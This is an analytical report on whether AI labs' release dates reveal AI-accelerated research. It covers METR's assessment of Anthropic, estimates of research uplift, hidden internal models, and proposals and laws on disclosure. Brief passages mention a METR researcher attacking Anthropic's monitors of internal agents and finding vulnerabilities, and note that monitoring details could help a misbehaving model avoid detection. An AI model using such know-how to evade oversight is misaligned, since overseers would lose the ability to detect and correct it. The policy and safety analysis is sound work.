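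Shipping a product involves other steps besides review. Cowork can read and delete people's files, so Anthropic runs it inside a sealed-off virtual computer. Anthropic also added protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed some files. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announced ChatGPT Wallet in November, which lets an AI agent make purchases that its user approves. A product like that presumably needs agreements with payment companies and a way to handle disputes, and faster coding doesn't help much with either.

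Cowork's dates illustrate how much these steps can reduce the benefit of faster coding. Suppose the preview would have taken ten weeks to build without AI, instead of a week and a half, and the 87 days before general release would have stayed the same. AI would then have made the build nearly seven times as fast, but the whole project would have taken 14 weeks instead of 22, which is only about 1.6 times as fast.

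### False alarms and hidden work

The simplest way for a lab to ship more without any help from AI is to hire more people, as the extra developers in He and colleagues' company show. More money also helps, because it pays for both people and chips. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in that quarter. A company growing that fast would probably launch more products even if its engineers had never used Claude.

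New training methods can also speed up progress. The acceleration that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs had deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. AI-written code may have contributed little to the acceleration.

A change of strategy can make a lab seem to ship faster or slower. OpenAI could merge its coding models into its main line, and Anthropic did something similar with products in September 2026, when it began making everything in Cowork available from any Claude conversation. Customers got more, but a count of separate products would have fallen by one.

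Work that customers never see is just as hard to account for. AI may be writing research experiments, testing models for dangerous behaviour or building internal tools like the one Lopopolo describes. If a lab moved all its AI labour from apps to research, its product launches could slow down while its hidden progress sped up. That would be the most misleading case for Mollick's test, since the lab with the most effective self-improvement might release the fewest products.

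Some improvements reach customers as lower prices. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price, and that Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work while costing 40% less to run than Opus 5. Counting only flagship releases, without the Opus line, would leave out both improvements, even though making a model much cheaper can take as much engineering as making a slightly better one.

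### A pattern that would be harder to explain away

Stronger evidence would be a rise in output per employee across many products at once, with no drop in quality. Measuring output per employee removes most of the effect of hiring. A rise across many products is hard to attribute to one talented team or one project that happened to suit AI. Steady quality would show that the lab wasn't just releasing unfinished work. It could be judged by outages, withdrawn features and whether customers keep using new releases.

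Looking at many products also makes a modest effect easier to detect. Suppose AI raises a lab's launches by 30%, as in Demirer and colleagues' results for releases. A lab that averages 20 launches a year would then have 26. If launches come at random, the lab would have between 16 and 24 in about two-thirds of years even without AI's effect, so 26 would not be unusual. With an average of 100 launches, the same range is about 90 to 110, so 130 would stand out. An outsider following only five or six flagship models could not reliably detect an effect of that size.

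The rise would also have to continue, because a switch to smaller releases raises the count only once, while AI that keeps getting better at engineering should raise output again the next year. Even a continued rise in output per employee could have other causes, such as using more contractors or buying chips that let the same staff run more experiments.

The software company that doubled its pull requests is the closest documented example of this pattern. Output per developer rose in almost every group of staff, and the share of reversed changes didn't increase. Even with more than two years of internal records, He and colleagues could say only that AI had raised output per developer about 1.5 to 2.09 times. An outsider watching a lab usually doesn't know how much its staff use AI or how many work on each product.

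## What did an inside look find that public releases had not shown?

From August to October 2026, the evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic with data that outsiders almost never see. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. The assessment is the best check so far on how much people miss when they can see only a lab's public models.

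### How METR studied Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

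The data covered unreleased models as well as public ones. To put both on one timeline, METR dated a model that Anthropic had never released by the day it became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Outsiders usually lack it when they try to work out a release lag.

METR did not ask to try the unreleased models for this project, but it had tested one of them under a separate agreement. On 9 November, METR (2026) revealed that "Model 3 Early" in its assessment was a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had tested by 23 September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 the same day, so a version of the model had existed for at least 47 days before launch. Some of the progress that looked hidden in METR's report therefore became public four days after the report.

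### About twice the old pace

The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The chart that dprkay redrew from the report shows a new pace of about 29 points a year, which implies an old pace of about 15.

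METR's overall conclusion also rests on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. They would not have been surprised if the improvement was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so that could not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then by that guess Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

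The staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each one took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR was therefore mostly measuring how much AI helps people do research, rather than how much it improves itself without them.

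### Why the figure could be too high or too low

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and how to model the difficulty of the tasks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The true acceleration could therefore be well below 1.5.

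When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the rise since then look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the lower figure misleading.

The comparison also depends on Anthropic's pace in the years before October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 18 points a year, for example, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.6 times. But METR acknowledged that Anthropic might be closer to automating its research than the evidence suggested, in which case the acceleration would be larger than METR estimated.

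A faster rise on benchmarks may not mean an equally fast rise in useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models were predicted to complete 80% of the time, based on their capability scores, with the length two labs measured on their own work. The predicted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. These data come from other labs and use a different measure, but they are a good reason not to read METR's result as a doubling of everything Claude can do.

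The most serious challenge to METR's 80% is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got its speed-up from reasoning training, as OpenAI had in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best public score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when coding agents were still too weak for anyone to credit them with the change. If AI's help had been added to the gains from reasoning, one might expect the industry to have doubled its pace twice, and nostalgebraist points out that it has not.

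METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has continued. OpenAI's rate also stayed higher after 2024, so Anthropic's staying higher doesn't show that AI took over as the cause. METR had other reasons for thinking AI did, but Anthropic redacted them.

### What the public models alone showed

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that the company took a single step up at Mythos and then carried on at its old pace. Someone looking only at the public models could have concluded that it did.

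A one-time jump and a lasting speedup are hard to tell apart at first because both begin with a high score. After a one-time jump, Anthropic's models should have gone back to gaining about 15 points a year, so each new model that beats that rate is evidence for a lasting speedup.

METR's wording is more cautious than Mowshowitz's. According to Brinsa, the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit the chart, but found that a jump combined with a smaller change of pace fits it quite well. Researchers would also have needed time to put Mythos to use, and its effect on later models would have taken longer. Assuming the change of pace began ten weeks after the jump, dprkay estimated the new rate at 1.69 times the old one. So the chart is good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up for more than a moment,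 but weaker evidence that its pace doubled.

The scores Kaplan published in December allow a further check. Anthropic's public models gained 4.8 points in the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, compared with about 2.9 expected at the old pace. The two-point excess is suggestive but could easily be noise. The best unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, when the old pace would have given about four. That larger gain is much harder to explain as a single step in the spring.

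The unreleased models did less to change the estimated *size* of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models had already put it at about 1.7, and that adding the recent internal models raised this to 1.9. nostalgebraist could see Anthropic's change of pace from Epoch AI's public scores alone. A careful outsider could therefore have got close to METR's number, but would have had much more trouble telling whether the faster pace would last or how much of it came from AI.

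Many well-informed people had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Access to a model before its release doesn't show how fast capabilities are improving either. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with little information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR could not find the limit of its abilities, but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This is compatible with what METR found in the autumn, because a model can be on trend when the trend has steepened. METR needed dated scores from a series of models to see how steep the trend was.

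Even METR's chart was easy to misread without the models' names. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and Model 3 Early shared dates with public models and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay guessed that each pair were versions of the same pretrained model. But Model 3 Early turned out to be Mythos 5.2, which was not yet public, so the guess was probably wrong for that pair.

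### How much research labour would it take?

If AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

Training compute was not growing any faster than before, so better methods had to supply the whole acceleration. If methods used to provide a share s of progress, they must now improve a times as fast, where

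s × a + (1 − s) = 2, so a = 1 + 1/s

This gives 2.5 if methods previously provided two-thirds of progress, and 3 if they provided half. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra models the speed of research on methods with a Cobb–Douglas formula like Greenblatt's, but with equal exponents of 0.5 for labour and for the computing used in experiments. With no extra computing, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra uses "labour" to mean researcher uplift, not headcount.

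Cotra then raises the figure to perhaps 10, because good ideas get harder to find. Leaving computing aside, suppose a lab has to double its research labour every year to keep its old pace. At twice the pace, it uses up two years' worth of the easier ideas in one year, so it needs four times the labour by the end of that year. If hiring only doubles the labour, the uplift from AI also has to double, say from 5 to 10.

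Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it adds little support. People voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and developers have badly overestimated their own speed-up before.

Estimates from earlier in the year were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6. Kwa's central estimate, based on code from the spring, was about 2.5. Newer models could have raised the uplift, but it would have had to quadruple in a few months to get from Kwa's figure to Cotra's.

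### Where the calculation could fail

METR's doubling is uncertain, and squaring magnifies any error. The table shows the labour uplift needed for several rates of overall progress. It assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that methods previously provided two-thirds of progress, and it leaves out the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. Each column uses a different exponent for labour in the research formula, across the range that Greenblatt considered somewhat plausible.

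| Overall progress compared with before | Labour exponent 0.7 | Labour exponent 0.5 | Labour exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 times | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 3 times | 5.7 | 12 | 59 |

METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, so its result is compatible with an uplift below two or above ten. Cotra's estimate of 10 is reasonable if there was a true doubling, but it is not a measurement.

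The Cobb–Douglas form also assumes that extra labour can substitute fairly well for computing. If it can't, even unlimited labour might not be enough. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, research on methods could never go more than twice as fast without more computing, but the row for doubled progress requires it to go 2.2 times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the strongest claims about computing as a bottleneck are wrong, since progress has already roughly doubled without hitting it, but thinks computing could still become a bottleneck later.

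That conclusion assumes that AI's labour caused the doubling. Davidson believes that part of it, though probably a small part, came from progress getting easier, as when labs learned to train models with reinforcement learning. The larger that part is, the less extra labour Anthropic needed. Anyone who accepts that progress sped up but doubts that AI did much of the work has to believe that each unit of research effort now achieves more than before.

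More computing power for experiments would also lower the estimate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument was about the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If Anthropic had 1.5 times as much of this as the old trend would have provided, the labour needed for a doubling would fall from 4.8 times to 3.2 times.

### How little of it reached the release dates

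Suppose Cotra is right and Anthropic's researchers now work ten times as fast, but limited computing power and harder problems mean that overall progress only doubles. If each release still improved on the last by the same amount, Anthropic would make twice as many, say eight flagship releases a year instead of four. But a lab that averages four a year, at random times, would make eight or more in about 5% of years by chance. Among five such labs, at least one would do so in nearly a quarter of years.

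Outsiders could learn even less from Anthropic's actual yearly count, because it rose no more than Google's did in the second half of 2026. The release dates gave no good reason to think that Anthropic in particular had transformed its research, and they would have looked much the same if its uplift had been two instead of ten.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

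METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The public can't examine the reasons for this finding because Anthropic removed the analysis.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since rivals could use a list of what sped up its research. It also means that a lab is likely to be most reluctant to release the most informative evidence about its hidden progress.

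Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. Because this was a possible conflict of interest, a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

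All of this concerns one lab. METR's figure of 1.4 comes from an analysis of benchmark scores that used other developers' models but not their internal data, so it doesn't show how much AI has sped up research at OpenAI or Google.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months earlier, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

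METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was true of that number, but it would also have been true of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The factor of two mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

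METR had raised a related concern when it reviewed the previous risk report, from February. It accepted that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no", and its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. On 10 November, the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. By the time the public learned from METR's review that the July models might have crossed the threshold, 113 days had passed and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

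## What would labs have to disclose for release dates to be readable?

A lab that knows outsiders are watching its release dates can make those dates nearly useless to them by releasing a slightly better model on a regular schedule and keeping its best one for its own staff. Suppose a lab's best public and internal models both start at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every six months, the lab releases a model 7 points better than the last, while its best internal model improves by 14 points.

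| Month | Best public model | Best internal model | Gap | How long ago the lab had a model as good as the public one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 157 | 164 | 7 | 3 months |
| 12 | 164 | 178 | 14 | 6 months |
| 18 | 171 | 192 | 21 | 9 months |
| 24 | 178 | 206 | 28 | 12 months |

(The last column assumes that internal progress is smooth.) The public record looks normal throughout, with two releases a year and a gain of 14 points a year, which matches the recent trend for the best public models. Neither the release dates nor the size of each jump would reveal that the gap is widening by 14 points a year.

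The lab could do this without lying or even intending to hide anything. It might distil a cheaper model from its newest internal one before each launch because customers won't pay for the large one. Anthropic's gap grew from about one point to seven between August and November 2026 while it released three strong models, and nothing suggests that it planned those releases to hide the gap.

Competition pushes labs to release their best models, so a lab can hold its own back longest if it is well ahead or if all the leading labs are holding back by similar amounts.

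### Four facts that would help

The date when staff first used a model would show whether a quiet lab has a working model at all. Outsiders would need this date for the lab's best internal model as well as for the models it releases. In the example above, each public model might be only a few weeks old at launch, so its release lag would look reassuringly short.

"First use" also needs a definition, because labs keep changing models while staff are using them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal systems don't need the stable versions that customers expect, so a lab can keep retraining them and connecting them to other systems. METR handled this at Anthropic by dating an unreleased model from the day most employees could use it. This rule is workable, but a small research team could have the model for months before that day.

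Publishing the best internal model's score on a shared benchmark would help show whether a lab is holding back a better model or has stopped making progress. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests long software tasks. Other labs can run their models on these tests, but not on Anthropic's own index. Both tests may be getting too easy for the best models, so labs would need to replace them from time to time. Labs should also disclose how much computing power they used, since a model can score much higher if it runs for longer.

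If labs disclosed the reason for a delay, outsiders could tell a failed training run from a safety pause, a chip shortage or a government request. The reason is also the easiest of these facts to misrepresent, because a lab with a disappointing model could say it needed more time for safety testing. Outsiders could judge this claim better if they also had the model's score. If the unreleased model did worse than the lab's public flagship on most tests, they would have good reason to doubt that the lab was holding it back because it was too powerful.

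Knowing how much of a lab's research is done by AI would help to explain fast releases. OpenAI made one of the fullest attempts to measure this in September 2026. It sorted its coding agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that output in all six had grown since January. It also reported that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of its main technical help channels and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

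These figures don't show how much the agents' work was worth. Outsiders would also need to know the lab's headcount and computing power to separate the effect of AI's help from that of extra staff and chips.

Charnock and colleagues considered asking labs how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority. That is reasonable for their purpose of judging whether internal use is safe, since a model used internally for a year isn't necessarily more dangerous than one used for a week. But duration may be the most useful item on their list for interpreting release dates.

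They also name four disclosures that labs should make first. One is a broad account of how internal models' abilities differ from public models', which addresses the gap directly. Another is the share of training pipeline changes that a human expert reviews. This would give outsiders a rough idea of how far the lab has automated its most important work, although a lab can automate the coding and still have people check all of it. The other two, on the lab's safeguards and how it watches for bad behaviour, would do little to explain a release date.

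### Which models should count?

Charnock and colleagues would count any model that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes its research, development or core infrastructure. Examples are writing training code, generating data and testing other models. They would include models that the public can also use, arguing that public access doesn't change outsiders' interest in how much freedom a lab gives its AI and what controls it has.

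They would reserve the term "unreleased models" for models that no one, or almost no one, outside the developer can use. These models pose some risks of their own. For example, outsiders who have never tested a model may find it very hard to judge how much harm a thief could do with it.

The broad definition is better for safety, because a public model with access to a lab's training code can damage it just as an unreleased one can. But the definition could hide information outsiders need to interpret release dates. One proposed disclosure is the share of a lab's internal computing that goes to internally deployed models. If a public model that writes training code counts as internally deployed, this share could be close to 100% at a lab with no unreleased model, so labs would have to report unreleased models separately.

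The definition could also miss a finished model that nobody uses for privileged tasks, such as one a lab has shelved. Charnock and colleagues think exclusive models will very likely be used for such tasks. This is probably true of strong models, but an outsider trying to tell whether a lab has stalled or is withholding models would also want to know about shelved failures.

### How often should labs report?

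Labs could add a section on internal use to system cards, the documents they already publish with new models. This would be convenient, but a lab that released nothing for a year would also disclose nothing about its internal use during that time. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

The trigger for significant changes matters because 90 days is long compared with recent lags. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for 42 days before the company announced it. If reports came every 90 days on a schedule unrelated to the model's progress, the chance of one falling within those 42 days would be 42/90, or about 47%. If reports came monthly, at least one would have fallen within that period.

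"Significant" is also hard to define. Charnock and colleagues discuss one proposal that would require a new report when a change invalidates the lab's published safety case, its argument that its internal use is safe. Labs would then not have to report trivial updates. But a lab could make its models much more capable and still believe its safety case held, and the growing gap would go unreported until the next scheduled date.

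### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that address internal use, but none of these rules requires a lab to publish the date or score of its best unreleased model. The table lists these rules and two bills that had not become law by early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Quarterly summaries of the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency services office |
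| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Similar quarterly summaries | State regulators |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025 | How a model has been used, including to develop other models | EU AI Office |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, September 2025 | Code, data and model weights on request, but no enforcement for purely internal systems | Federal government |
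| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Bill, December 2026 | Monthly reports on the most advanced models and how the lab divides its computing | The public |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A summary of such risks may contain little information about the pace of progress. For example, METR rated the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models as low, even though AI might already have doubled the company's pace.

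Labs must also publish a general framework for managing these risks, including those from internal use, but they can redact it to protect intellectual property, according to the California Senate. Labs have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could reveal that a hidden model exists, but only after something has gone wrong.

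SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, which matters because staff may be the only people who can tell that a confidential summary is false. But Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. New York's law has no whistleblower protections. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

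The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The exemption is narrow, but a model kept purely for AI research, the kind that matters most for hidden progress, might be the most likely to qualify. The code's detailed model reports are due when a lab puts a model on the market, which is too late to help explain a long gap between releases while it is happening.

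### Have the gaps in regulation closed?

In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identified three weaknesses in these rules: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. All three remained in late 2026, though California had started to address the third.

On scope, the paper noted that SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on undefined terms, such as using a model "extensively". Ten months later, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's choices in carrying out SB 53 still included which companies such laws should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

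The reporting schedule hasn't changed either. California and New York require quarterly summaries, but neither law specifies which changes to a system would require an update before the next summary. In the EU, the lab itself decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

California has done more about verification. In 2026 it passed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. These laws should make it easier to find someone qualified to check a lab's reports, but they don't appear to require labs to accept a check. In November the state's experts were still recommending mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).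 They also recommended transparency about automated AI research and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker announced on 4 December, would go much further. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would apply to the five labs moving fastest, and independent evaluators would verify their monthly reports. It would also limit the share of computing a lab could use for recursive self-improvement, and make labs wait before using a new model internally to train others.

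The waiting period is meant to slow labs down, but it might also be the most useful part for interpreting release dates. To enforce it, the state would have to know when a model became usable and when the lab began using it to train others. Someone would therefore have to record the date that outsiders now lack, although the public might not see it.

### The case against disclosure

Labs have good reasons not to publish everything. If one lab revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Details of how a lab monitors its models could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, avoid detection. Thieves would need only a date and score to identify which lab had the model most worth stealing.

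Disclosure rules can also discourage testing, because a lab that must report every result might run fewer tests to avoid learning things it would rather not publish. Requiring specific tests would prevent this, but running them takes time and computing power, and tests of long, complex tasks are hard to make reliable.

Charnock and colleagues think that labs can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors, and delaying some public disclosures. Outsiders could still learn a lot from delayed disclosures. In the example at the start of this section, the internal model improves by 28 points a year, so a score published 90 days late would be about 7 points too low. After two years, outsiders would still learn of a gap of about 21 points, whereas they would have seen nothing unusual in the release record alone.

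Confidential reporting is normal in other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors at power plants, and drug companies have to submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people. But those regulators can check what they are told, while California receives only a lab's summary of its risk assessment, without the data behind it. Confidential reports also wouldn't help investors, independent researchers or the public interpret a release date.

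Outside assessors can do some of the checking. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models for a risk report in May 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe the report as the first to assess the risks of internal use across several companies. Earlier that year, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR needed the companies' permission for this work, and Anthropic's redactions later that year showed that an assessor may be unable to disclose much of what it learns.

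Labs should have to answer fixed questions with numbers and ranges, because a written record deters false statements better than vague ones. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify, but argue that labs have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This seems too optimistic, since Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its private estimate but gave readers very little information.

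### OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

OpenAI wrote on 6 September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants regulators to make labs publish this progress, according to The Next Web. Three days after OpenAI's post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory federal rules with common measures of progress and independent assessment. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, would apply the safety requirements only to the few well-funded labs building the most capable systems.

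OpenAI would benefit from compulsory disclosure, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. A lab that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none back, whereas under a common rule it learns as much about them as they learn about it. This is a reason to think voluntary disclosure will remain patchy, even if every lab would prefer that they all disclosed.

OpenAI's federal plan, published in June, would override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The institute also warned that the plan depends on steps it doesn't spell out. If Congress overrode the state laws before a federal body was ready to measure self-improvement, regulators could lose the quarterly summaries they now get, with no replacement.

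OpenAI also said it would balance transparency against the need to protect security and proprietary information. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. A law with a broad exception on these grounds could leave outsiders with charts of how much code AI writes, but no date or score for the lab's best internal model.
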